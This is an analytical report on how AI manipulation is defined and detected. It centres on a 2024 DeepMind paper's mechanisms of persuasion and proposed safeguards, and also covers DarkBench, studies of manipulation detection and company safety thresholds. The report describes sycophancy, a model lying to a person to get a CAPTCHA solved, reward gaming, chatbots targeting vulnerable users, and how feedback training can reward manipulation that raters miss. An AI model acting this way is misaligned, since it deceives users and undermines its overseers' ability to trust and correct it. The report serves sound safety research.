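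Some writers extend "persuasion" to force and threats, while Susser and colleagues had reserved it for rational persuasion. The 2024 paper, which Susser co-wrote, takes a middle position, treating manipulation as a kind of persuasion instead of its opposite. The word "persuasive" in its title therefore covers both honest and dishonest influence.

Some branches of the tree overlap. The paper's example of exploitation is a system that takes advantage of a user's weak grasp of a language to manipulate her, so the same act counts as both exploitation and manipulation. A note extends coercion to threatening language, but the paper also lists threats as a manipulative strategy.

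### Two definitions of an output

The definitions apply to outputs, the replies that a system produces, and not to systems or whole conversations. They share an opening clause.

| | Rationally persuasive output | Manipulative output |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change a behaviour, belief or preference | The same |
| Means | Relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or misrepresenting information |
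| Effect on reasoning | None required | Likely to subvert or degrade "the cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" of the user's decision-making |

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cognitive bias is the predictable error that a shortcut can lead to. The word "reinforce" in the opening clause matters for chatbots that flatter, because strengthening an existing belief is enough to satisfy that clause. The café owner already believed in her plan, and praise only made her surer of it.

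The clause about means contains an "or", so manipulation can still work through either bias or falsehood. Under the clause about reasoning, both routes damage the way a person decides, which is the long-standing concern of the ethics tradition. In the 2021 definition, the common element was a benefit to the agent. The 2024 definition comes closer to a single concept, although it offers no test for cognitive autonomy or integrity.

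El-Sayed and colleagues introduce manipulation by quoting Susser's phrase "intentionally and covertly", but their definition requires neither intention nor covertness. It also drops the 2021 condition that the agent must benefit. As a result, it classifies the cases from earlier in this report differently.

| Case | 2021 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A booking assistant falsely says one room is left; the guest upgrades | Manipulation | Manipulation |
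| The same claim; the guest declines | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the claim was likely to work |
| A chatbot uses a guilt trip it learned from novels, with no reward for doing so | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| A chatbot praises the café plan; the owner signs the lease and rates nothing | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation |
| An assistant trained only for accuracy reads from an out-of-date room list | Error | Manipulation, read literally |
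| A chatbot truthfully threatens to end the conversation, and the user gives in | Manipulation, if the agent benefits | Unclear |

The second, third and fourth rows are improvements from the ethicist's point of view, because the user's complaint no longer depends on how the company trained the system. The fifth row is a loss, because the 2024 definition drops the distinction that Kenton and Everitt's earlier paper made between error and deception. Examples in the 2024 paper's appendix suggest that its authors saw no need for the distinction. One chatbot is said to have "manipulated a lawyer" into believing in court cases that did not exist. That was almost certainly an ordinary fabrication, and a company would fix it with better sources, not by checking whether training had rewarded the chatbot for misleading lawyers.

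A footnote in the paper could help fix this problem. It cites work by Murray Shanahan, another of the paper's twenty authors, that distinguishes between speakers who sincerely believe a falsehood, those who assert it with malicious intent, and those who assert it without any plan. Only the malicious speaker deceives in the ordinary human sense. The footnote describes the paper's own usage as a simplification.

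The threat in the last row is difficult for a different reason. If the chatbot really will end the conversation, it has misrepresented nothing, and a lonely user who gives in may be judging a real loss correctly. The threat then counts as manipulation only if his fear of losing the chatbot is treated as a bias. The 2021 definition covered this case with its condition about pressure. Noggle's account in *Manipulation* (2025) would also cover it, provided the user gives in against his own better judgement.

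The 2024 definition of manipulation leaves out incentives almost entirely, but one of the paper's examples includes them. Its map of harms describes a romantic AI companion that persuades a user that nobody else cares for him as much, "so as to maximise engagement time". An alignment researcher would start from the incentive to maximise engagement, but under the 2024 definition the companion's reply is manipulative whether or not anyone rewarded engagement.

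### What "likely to" requires

Under the 2024 definition, a reply can be manipulative before anyone has read it, whereas the 2021 definition required a human response. A company can therefore test a model for manipulation before release, but finding a manipulative reply doesn't establish that any person was manipulated.

The word "likely" can mean more than half the time. Then the false claim about the last room fails the opening clause, because only 25% of the guests who hear it upgrade. So does nearly every scam message ever sent. But El-Sayed and colleagues list personalised scams among the harms they worry about, so they need a weaker, comparative reading:

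$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{reply}) > P(\text{change} \mid \text{no reply})$$

If 5% of guests would upgrade without any message, the false claim passes easily, but so does an honest description that persuades 10%, so the other clauses have to distinguish the two. Comparing the false claim with an honest reply would isolate the effect of the lie, but the definition doesn't specify which comparison to use.

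The probability also depends on who is reading. The paper notes that arguments in technical language the listener can't follow are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The same dense statistical case for a drug could therefore rationally persuade a doctor but manipulate her patient. An appendix lists conditions that make people easier to influence, including youth, loneliness and a lack of knowledge about the subject. Someone grading a reply on its own doesn't know these things about the reader.

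El-Sayed and colleagues also acknowledge that human raters may miss manipulation, or even reward it as they do flattery, because much of it works below the level of awareness. Two months earlier, Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) had raised a similar doubt about training systems on human ratings, since people's judgements about manipulation differ, sometimes strikingly, from the accounts that philosophers defend. Klenk also imagines a system that gradually changes its users' idea of what manipulation is, until they approve of being tricked. Their new opinion would not be a good reason to revise the definition.

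A grader also cannot rely on the wording. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Later DeepMind experiments on people could measure whether talking to a model changed their beliefs and choices. Such changes are evidence of influence, but whether the person's reasoning suffered is a separate judgement.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

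Outcome harms come from the belief or action that persuasion produces, while process harms come from the way the person was influenced, whatever she goes on to do. El-Sayed and colleagues apply this distinction to both kinds of persuasion.

| | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | No | Yes, to autonomy or cognitive integrity |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

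Sound arguments can still lead to harm. In the paper's diet example, a system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and he goes on to develop restrictive habits or an eating disorder. He has suffered an outcome harm but no process harm. In a similar case, a parent accepts good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The parent still reasoned well, because on the paper's account the quality of reasoning depends on the evidence a person has, not on how things turn out.

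In their account of process harm, El-Sayed and colleagues adopt Noggle's view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

The "yes" in the table is stronger than the definition allows, which requires only that a manipulative reply be likely to degrade someone's decision-making. If a user recognises a guilt trip and ignores it, she has still received a manipulative reply, but it is hard to say what harm the process did to her. In Susser and colleagues' 2019 account, this is only an attempt at manipulation. It would be more accurate to say that manipulative replies carry a risk of process harm.

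Autonomy also appears under both kinds of harm. Process harm damages it, and the paper's map of harms includes it as one of eight categories, alongside economic, physical and political harm. That entry describes people who rely on a system for important choices until they lose the skill, or the wish, to make them. The two uses are compatible if process harm concerns one decision and the map entry concerns a person's capacity to decide over months or years. But much of the influence that weakens this capacity may involve no manipulative replies.

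### Why start from the process

In 2024, technology companies' policies mostly targeted harmful outcomes, for example by prohibiting content that might encourage self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that this works in clear cases, and use calorie counting to show where it doesn't. Advice to track calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight, so a rule based on outcomes would have to both allow and forbid the same advice. The paper gives five reasons for also working on process harm.

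The nature of the interaction is a good reason to care about process. A chatbot can adjust its approach after each answer and, over a long conversation, influence the user in steps too small to notice. The group thinks a precautionary approach is justified because nobody reviews most of these conversations. But this concern fits poorly with a definition of single outputs. Suppose a companion chatbot very slightly discourages a user from seeing his friends in each of two hundred replies. Each reply may be too weak to count as likely to change anything, even though together they leave him isolated.

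They also appeal to consensus, since people disagree about which diets, votes or purchases are bad but hardly anyone defends manipulation. Part of this agreement is only about the word, though, because philosophers still dispute what it covers. Cohen (2025), in *The concept and ethics of manipulation*, denies that manipulation is typically bad. Consensus is strong on gaslighting but much weaker on using a flattering tone or presenting a statistic favourably.

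Tractability is the most convincing of the five reasons. A company can read and change what its model writes, but it seldom learns what a user did after the conversation, and an outcome such as a change in weight has many causes. This advantage is greatest for false statements and obvious pressure tactics, and smaller when the question is whether a true but emotional reply damaged someone's reasoning.

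Another reason, which they call double impact, is that people who reason badly tend to choose badly, so less manipulation should mean fewer harmful outcomes of many kinds. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, which one could test by comparing how people fared after reaching the same decision through either honest or manipulative conversations.

The last reason is neglect: because companies had concentrated on outcomes, work on process would add something new.

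The group also claims that it can judge the risk of process harm without knowing the context, since manipulation always harms autonomy. But its own remark about technical language counts against this. If the same argument is rational persuasion for a doctor and manipulation for her patient, then process harm also depends on context, though perhaps less than outcome harm does.

### Covertness and indifference

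A footnote in the paper cites Klenk's objection, in *(Online) Manipulation*, that manipulation is sometimes overt. El-Sayed and colleagues respond that many accounts still treat covertness as an important factor. This doesn't answer his counterexamples, but they don't undermine the paper's definition, which doesn't require covertness. The objection does apply to another footnote, which distinguishes coercion from manipulation by calling coercion overt and manipulation covert.

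There are good counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home, and buyers may know what she is doing and still like the house more because of the smell. Some online services make cancelling a subscription so tiring that customers give up, fully aware of why. Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so the burden falls on victims to spot tricks when the person using them ought to stop.

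A chatbot that asks "are you sure?" ten times before it cancels a subscription is harder to classify under the 2024 definition than the cookies. The chatbot doesn't lie, and tiredness isn't obviously a cognitive bias. The definition's clause about reasoning covers the damage, since exhausted people decide badly, but its clause about means may exclude the case.

Klenk himself defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. He first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the first word suggested laziness, when manipulators often plan with great care. This definition doesn't require malice and can apply to software. A recommender whose function is to hold attention, and not to show people reasons, is manipulative by this standard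 even if nobody wanted it to be.

The two accounts disagree about an assistant that is trained only to increase sales and learns to give only relevant, true information because that sells best. El-Sayed and colleagues would classify its replies as rational persuasion. Klenk would call them manipulative, because the assistant would have lied if lying had sold more. The accounts also disagree about a tutor that sincerely tries to explain a risk but picks a vivid, misleading anecdote. The 2024 definition would count the tutor's reply as manipulation, but Klenk's would not.

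A company that has only the transcript can't apply Klenk's test to the sales assistant, which is a reason to prefer a definition based on outputs. But the company also can't tell from the transcript what the assistant will do when honest facts no longer persuade customers to buy. An alignment researcher would want to know that, and in this respect Klenk, a philosopher, is closer to the alignment tradition than the paper Kenton and Everitt co-wrote.

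Klenk admits that his own account may count all generative systems as manipulative, because a program that predicts text is indifferent to truth. He also has no finished method for detecting indifference. His initial idea is to compare a system's reply with what it would have produced for the same user if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and to treat a gap between the two as a warning sign. El-Sayed and colleagues could borrow this idea without the rest of his theory, since it supplies the comparison that the phrase "likely to" leaves unspecified.

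### Emotion and shortcuts in good reasoning

Heuristics are often sensible, though the definition treats them as weak points to be exploited. Someone who guesses that the more familiar of two cities is the larger one will usually be right. Klenk adds that people accept most of what credible sources tell them without conscious deliberation, and that this isn't manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues recognize this, citing the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that intuition and simple rules can beat lengthy analysis when a situation is uncertain.

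Their definition can handle these cases through its clause about reasoning. Suppose a chatbot lists a drug's most dangerous side effect first because people remember what comes first. The reply uses a mental shortcut, but it isn't manipulative because it helps the patient decide better. The word "exploiting" is harder to apply because it normally implies a purpose. If no purpose is required, a system exploits a heuristic whenever its reply happens to work through one, as nearly every reply does, and only the clause about reasoning can separate manipulative replies from the rest.

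Emotions raise a similar problem. El-Sayed and colleagues write that sound thinking takes relevant emotional information into account, yet they list stirring up negative emotions, including guilt, as a manipulative strategy. Both statements can be true if some emotional appeals are relevant and others aren't. But as Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once appeals to emotion can count as rational, we still need to determine which ones do, and that is close to the question a definition of manipulation was supposed to answer.

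Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish a cruel message to a colleague. The chatbot asks how he would feel if he received it, and he feels ashamed and deletes the draft. Few people would call this manipulation, even though it works through guilt and gives him no new facts, probably because his shame fits the situation. The 2021 definition's condition about faulty mental states offered a way to test whether an emotion is fitting, and the 2024 definition would be clearer with a similar condition.

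Framing is a harder case. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Suppose 70% agree after the first wording and 50% after the second. Neither figure shows how many would have agreed without the influence of framing, so it is unclear which wording degraded the decision. A chatbot can give both numbers, but the order it gives them in may also influence patients.

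Some defenders of nudges, small deliberate changes to how a choice is presented, conclude that choosing a frame can't be manipulative because some frame is unavoidable. The encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train who can't help bumping into people, but still may not use the crush to push a rival for a job out of the closing doors. This reply is persuasive, but it depends on the man acting deliberately, so a definition that ignores intention can't use it. Such a definition would have to judge a chatbot that happens to put survival first in the same way as one whose operator earns money from surgery.

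### Manipulation that helps, and replies that mix both kinds

El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people want to be persuaded, and sign up for coaching and weight-loss services for that reason. Suppose a woman asks an exercise app to shame her whenever she skips the gym. If her request means that the messages respect her autonomy, they fall outside the definition. If shame degrades her decisions, the app causes a process harm even though she asked for the messages. The definition allows either answer, and Klenk leaves open whether consent makes such tactics legitimate.

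Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious example. A woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but begins to waver, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation supports a choice she made autonomously, yet it would have been better to help her honestly. One explanation is that the friend reduced her autonomy briefly but protected it over the longer term. The idea of a process harm that a good outcome can outweigh fits this case well.

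According to the same entry, Cohen thinks manipulation has a bad name only because the most extreme examples are bad. He counts as manipulation many non-rational ways of easing social life, such as calming an insecure person so that a conversation can go ahead. His view would contradict the "yes" under process harm if he were using the 2024 definition, but he uses the word more broadly. Calming someone down usually improves her judgement, so most of his harmless cases would not meet the definition's clause about reasoning and would not be covered by the table.

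Cohen's other main claim, that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, is more awkward for El-Sayed and colleagues. He argues that influences resemble the clear cases more or less closely, depending on features such as secrecy, the use of psychological weaknesses and unwanted effects on the target, and that there is no sharp boundary. The DeepMind group partly concedes this, writing that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation "is hard to sustain in practice". Its example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body.

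A chatbot can persuade rationally and manipulate in the same reply, for example with nine accurate sentences about heart disease and a tenth about how the user looks. The definition classifies whole outputs but doesn't specify how much manipulation makes a reply manipulative. Grading each sentence would catch the tenth, but would miss effects that depend on sentence order or on what the chatbot left out. A score for the whole reply would fit Cohen's view better than a yes or no, although a company that wants to block replies must still choose a cut-off.

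Because of this difficulty, the paper uses "persuasion" for both kinds from then on, and sorts the ways systems persuade by how much process harm each risks. Several philosophers would approve of this approach. According to the encyclopedia entry, revised in March 2026, there is no agreed definition, and Anne Barnhill advises applied ethicists to find the feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, similarly thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation, so long as it picks out what a government should regulate.

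## Six mechanisms of persuasion and the proposed safeguards

El-Sayed and colleagues identify six mechanisms by which generative AI can persuade people, honestly or otherwise, and divide them into 37 features that a developer could look for in a model. They reviewed the literature widely, held workshops with academics from fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept only the mechanisms that existing research clearly linked to persuasion.

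This procedure favours tactics that psychologists had already studied in people. El-Sayed and colleagues worry about gradual influence over a long conversation, in steps too small to notice, but none of the six mechanisms specifically covers it. They call the list a starting point and admit that some features overlap.

The paper also uses "mechanism" in two senses. In a footnote it means a psychological process that explains how people think and behave, while in the main text it covers "a model's functionalities and attributes" that let it persuade. Trust, for example, is a state of the user, while flattery is a property of the reply. The paper connects the two senses by listing model features under each mechanism, but the evidence for the connection is uneven, and much of it predates chatbots.

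### The mechanisms and the evidence for them

Trust and rapport are on the list because people tend to agree to requests from those they like, as the psychologist Robert Cialdini has argued. A chatbot can build rapport by flattering users, agreeing with whatever they say, or making relational statements, such as claims to depend on them emotionally. In a 1997 study by Fogg and Nass, people sometimes thought better of an interaction with a computer that praised them. Sycophancy has been observed directly in language models. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that larger models agreed more with users, even about wrong sums. The idea that a chatbot can gain trust by pretending to share someone's interests is only a hypothesis, drawn from research on humans.

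Rapport also helps honest persuasion, because people listen to reasons from those they trust. El-Sayed and colleagues still think it carries some inherent risk, because they believe AI systems cannot have feelings or bonds, so one that behaves like a friend always risks deceiving the user about what it is.

Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits to non-human things, is a closely related mechanism. A chatbot encourages it by calling itself "I", by taking a name or a role such as tutor, and by simulating emotion. Simulated emotion may not help the chatbot persuade, since the cited psychological research suggests that guilt makes people more likely to agree but anger sometimes makes them argue back. Although the paper covers only text, five of the nine features it lists, including gaze and touch, apply only to robots or avatars, and a sixth, tone of voice, requires speech.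 In one supporting study, a robot's touch reduced signs of stress such as a raised heart rate.

Personalisation means fitting a message to its audience. A chatbot can do this by remembering what the user said earlier, or by adapting to his views or a profile of his personality. The main evidence is research from the 1990s, which found that computer-tailored nutrition advice worked better than generic advice. El-Sayed and colleagues see little wrong with personalisation in itself. For example, a person with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to him.

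More of the evidence on deception and lack of transparency comes from AI systems. OpenAI reported in 2023 that a language model persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites, by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight. An appendix describes a well-known case from alignment research, in which a robot arm that was supposed to pick up a ball learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball. The evidence for another feature, the ability to produce believable answers in any context, is weak. The study cited for it found that most models were poor at understanding what people imply, which does not show whether anyone believed their answers.

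The mechanism that El-Sayed and colleagues call manipulative strategies includes fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats and false promises. It also includes "social conformity pressure", as when a chatbot tells a user that most people would disapprove of his choice. They adapted this strategy from peer pressure in the 2021 list of tactics, because a chatbot can't belong to anyone's peer group. The mechanism's definition is nearly the same as that of manipulation in general, so it is hard to separate from other mechanisms such as deception, which is also manipulation. In practice it covers the tactics that work through emotion and pressure. These include threats, although a threat that the chatbot would carry out doesn't easily fit the general definition.

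Alteration of the choice environment covers the way a system presents options. If someone asks a chatbot for the most important political questions, its answer can anchor what they think about next. A system can also set defaults, or cherry-pick by leaving out relevant facts. Every answer has to present its content in some order, so El-Sayed and colleagues don't treat this mechanism as inherently manipulative. It becomes manipulative when, for example, the arrangement distracts people from the most important information.

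### Ranking the mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm, the damage done by the way a person is influenced:

- higher risk: deception and lack of transparency, and manipulative strategies
- intermediate risk: anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and alteration of the choice environment
- lower risk: personalisation

Gaslighting is clearly high risk because it makes people doubt their own judgement, which makes bad decisions more likely. Personalisation ranks last because it can consist entirely of good reasons. For example, a system persuading people to take a train might mention speed to someone in a hurry and emissions to someone who worries about the climate. The group says the order isn't exact, invites others to contest it, and uses it only to decide which mechanisms need safeguards first.

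One of the paper's examples is hard to fit into this order. A model might identify highly neurotic users and send them frightening messages to make them act out of anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues list this under adaptation to a personality profile, a feature of personalisation, the mechanism with the lowest risk. But they also describe such personality traits as vulnerabilities that AI can exploit, and targeting vulnerabilities is central to Susser and colleagues' 2019 definition of manipulation.

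Suppose a company sells burglar alarms through a chatbot that exaggerates the risk of burglary. Of the chatbot's 1,000 users, 100 are prone to anxiety. The exaggeration persuades 40% of the anxious users and 5% of the others to buy an alarm.

| Who receives the frightening message | Messages | Sales | Sales per message | Messages found by reviewing 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | About 10 |
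| Anxious users only | 100 | 40 | 40% | About 1 |

Targeting does less damage in one respect, because fewer people buy out of fear. But each message is almost five times as effective, the buyers are all people who find fear hard to resist, and the company's reviewers will probably see one example or none. The other 900 users would describe the chatbot as perfectly sensible. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot similarly learned from simulated feedback to single out the few users who rewarded bad advice.

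The risk from personalisation depends on what accompanies it, which a ranking of single mechanisms can't capture. Here the harmful content comes from fearmongering, which is already near the top of the ranking, and a perfect safeguard against it would leave personalisation with nothing harmful to deliver. But an imperfect safeguard misses some messages, and personalisation determines who receives them. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that personalisation can make other mechanisms more effective, and say that the risk probably depends on the combination of features.

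### The proposed safeguards

Because the lead authors worked in industry, the paper concentrates on safeguards that developers can adopt themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues collected existing methods and considered how each might apply to the mechanisms of persuasion.

The proposed safeguards begin with evaluation, because developers need to measure manipulation to tell whether the other safeguards reduce it. One example is OpenAI's game *Make Me Say*, in which one AI system tries to get another, playing a human, to say a secret word without arousing its suspicion. These tests are easy to repeat, but the group also wanted tests on people, to check whether the automated results matched human reactions. It was developing experiments in which a model would try to persuade paid participants to do something innocuous, such as download a harmless fake virus. Participants who expect persuasion behave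 differently, but hiding the purpose raises questions of research ethics. DeepMind's later experiments on people counted eight manipulative cues, recognisable tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the models' replies.

Red teaming is a more adversarial form of evaluation in which testers repeatedly try to provoke a particular fault, such as gaslighting. It can show that a model is capable of a tactic, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

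A developer can also instruct a model to avoid named tactics, or to write like a neutral news reporter. This takes little effort and may help, but El-Sayed and colleagues see no principled reason to expect it to work reliably, and when an instruction fails, the cause is hard to find. Developers can also ask a model to label manipulative text, using the paper's definitions as instructions. But motivated attackers had bypassed earlier safety filters built this way, and asking models to reason step by step about sensitive subjects had made harmful output more likely.

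Training a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, usually gives better results. The methods use between 100 and 10,000 labelled examples, although one study got good results with as few as 80. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, had trained classifiers for three of the listed tactics: fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation (setting "us" against "them"). El-Sayed and colleagues take this as evidence that detection is feasible, but they give no accuracy figures. A developer could use such a classifier to filter a chatbot's replies, or as a reward model that gives manipulative replies lower scores during training.

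Feedback training can also use human ratings, with AI systems helping the raters. A second model might criticise a reply before a person scores it, or two models might debate and point out each other's tricks. In another version, people write rules that a model uses to criticise and revise replies. Alignment researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they hope the methods will still work when models become too subtle for people to supervise unaided.

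With interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, nobody would need to read and judge manipulative text. It is difficult in practice because large models have billions of parameters, and single units inside them respond to several unrelated concepts at once. Researchers had built experimental lie detectors for language models. El-Sayed and colleagues thought a similar approach might work for manipulation, but they also cited criticism of the lie detection methods, including a 2023 paper that Kenton helped write.

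### When raters like being manipulated

Raters who miss manipulation or reward it, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede they may, weaken feedback training. A small calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose raters notice a manipulative tactic with probability $d$. When they miss it, they give the reply 1 point more than an honest reply, because it is pleasant or convincing. When they notice it, they give it 3 points less. On average the tactic gains

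$$(1-d) - 3d = 1 - 4d$$

points, so training strengthens any tactic that raters notice less than a quarter of the time and weakens the rest. Crude threats would disappear and subtle flattery would spread. The company would see fewer complaints and might conclude that its model had become more honest.

An AI critic can help without being perfect. If it raises the chance of noticing a tactic from 20% to 40%, the tactic goes from gaining 0.2 points on average to losing 0.6. But the critic has to recognise manipulation that people miss, and it can't learn to do so from the labels of raters who miss the same things. Classifiers have the same weakness because they learn from labelled examples, and so do evaluations in which people grade the replies. Interpretability is less affected, though researchers would still have to decide which internal patterns count as manipulation.

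Another possible weakness is the Waluigi effect, named after a villain in Nintendo's video games. Training a model to avoid a behaviour may make it easier to provoke that behaviour with the right prompt. El-Sayed and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent this happens.

### Whether the two lists belong together

The mechanisms and safeguards come from several fields. Most of the mechanisms come from psychology and from research on how people react to computers and robots. The ethics tradition contributes the reason for ranking them, which is that some damage a person's autonomy and others need not. Among the safeguards, debate and interpretability come from alignment research. Classifiers come more from content moderation, where companies had long used them to find insults and hate speech.

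The strongest connection between the mechanisms and the safeguards is the proposal to use a manipulation classifier as a reward model. An ethicist or psychologist can explain why scapegoating bypasses someone's judgement, the classifier can label outputs that use it, and training can then penalise the model for producing them. If the classifier is accurate, AI ethics and AI safety research each contribute something the other can't.

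Apart from Jigsaw's classifiers and a few examples of red teaming, El-Sayed and colleagues don't match safeguards to mechanisms. Their account of interpretability, for example, is general enough to apply equally to bribery or racism. They also say little about which incentives produce which mechanism, though they note that RLHF, one of their safeguards, can teach models to flatter and project false confidence. A fuller joint account would identify the incentives behind each feature, for example by testing whether rewarding long conversations produces relational statements, and then whether removing the reward makes them rarer.

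### DarkBench

In March 2025, a group that included researchers from Apart Research and METR, two AI safety organisations, published *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test for dark patterns in chatbots. Designers use the term for features that push people into things they didn't intend, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The researchers chose six patterns by considering what a company that sells chatbot subscriptions might gain from. They wrote prompts meant to provoke each pattern, had language models write more, and reviewed the results. Fourteen models answered all 660 prompts once, and three language models judged every answer.

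The patterns correspond only partly to the 2024 mechanisms.

| Pattern in DarkBench | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Closest 2024 mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | Deception |
| User retention | Encouraging a sense of friendship | 77% | Trust and rapport |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% | None |
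| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person or another non-chatbot entity | 35% | Anthropomorphism |
| Brand bias | Favouring its own company or products | 29% | Alteration of the choice environment |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% | Trust and rapport |

Dark patterns appeared in 48% of the conversations, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Harmful generation is an odd category to include, because a user who asks for a misleading story and receives one has not been tricked. Leaving it out lowers the overall average only to about 47%. The prompts were designed to elicit dark patterns, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

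A few of the claims go further than the evidence. Kran and colleagues write that some models "are explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but biased answers can't show whether anyone designed the bias or the model picked it up from its training text. The models used as judges also showed signs of favouring related models, with Google's Gemini rating brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other judges did. People with expertise in dark patterns reviewed samples to check the judges' work.

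DarkBench has no category for fearmongering, guilt or threats, so it omits most of the 2024 ranking's manipulative strategies category, which sits near the top of that ranking. It also uses single answers, which give a model little chance to learn about a user and adapt, so the anxious user would never appear in it. Kran and colleagues don't claim full coverage, and suggest that models built to push subscriptions might shame people who try to decline.

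### Can anything detect manipulation reliably?

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognize harmful replies, as AI critics would need to. The researchers gave six models prepared examples of harmful replies, from a set of 401, and asked whether each was safe and what kind of harm it involved. The models' average accuracy was highest for physical harm (84.3%) and lowest for harm to autonomy (71.4%). If that pattern is general, AI critics are weakest at detecting the kind of harm that El-Sayed's group most wanted to prevent.

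The result is only suggestive. There are just 56 examples of autonomy harm, so the gap between it and the next weakest category, economic harm at 75.2%, is about two examples. According to the test's description, the models also had to classify only harmful replies, so a model that called every reply unsafe would have got that part of the task right, and the test would not have measured false alarms.

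*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a classifier that searches articles and posts for 23 persuasion techniques and highlights the sentences that use them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of technique uses it finds, averaged 23.7 out of 100 when every technique counted equally and 41.8 when every instance did. The test covered nine languages, three of which were not in the training data. The classifier checks published text rather than chatbot conversations, but its task is close to the one that Jigsaw's classifiers were meant to perform.

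Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the page for its public text-scoring service, lists main attributes such as toxicity, insults and threats, but not Jigsaw's three classifiers. It refers readers elsewhere for experimental models. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for migrating users.

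### Showing users the tactics

A company could also leave a manipulative reply unchanged and warn the user about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view, such as that they should take big risks with their savings. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a label on each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could open the label to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

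People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, while those with the labels moved 3.3 points. People with the labels also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable. Their intention to follow its advice was lower too, but by a smaller amount. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final view.

Few people confronted the chatbot even after the warning. The researchers classified 1,927 messages from users who had the labels. Users went along without any resistance in 40.5% of the messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to shift more, though the experiment can't show which caused which.

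The labels were accurate because the chatbot planned which tactic to use before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. No company will have such a plan for a chatbot that has picked up manipulative habits by accident. The researchers also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, little better than chance, and the researchers abandoned the attempt.

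This is the most direct evidence here that raters are a weak foundation for the other safeguards. The two raters were experts looking for manipulation, not its targets, and they still often disagreed. Some of the disagreement may come from overlapping categories, since one sentence can be both flattery and an appeal to authority. The models in Asif and colleagues' test scored much better, perhaps partly because every reply they judged was harmful and they had only seven kinds of harm to choose from, whereas the language model in this experiment had to identify particular tactics.

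It is also unclear from the study why the labels worked. No group received only the general warning, so the warning alone might account for much of the effect. No one talked to an honest chatbot with the labels switched on either. A classifier as unreliable as the one the researchers tried would often put warnings on honest replies too, and people might learn to distrust good advice or ignore the labels.

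## From research to thresholds at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and in EU law

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which commits it to checking its most capable models for severe risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research on what drives manipulation by generative AI. OpenAI, by contrast, had taken persuasion out of its own framework five months earlier. An EU ban on some manipulative uses of AI had applied since February.

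### The wording of Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built on critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In version 3.0, a model reaches the level for manipulation if its manipulative capabilities enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people are using it, and if this can reasonably be expected to result in "additional" harm "at severe scale". The company marks the level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, kept the wording.

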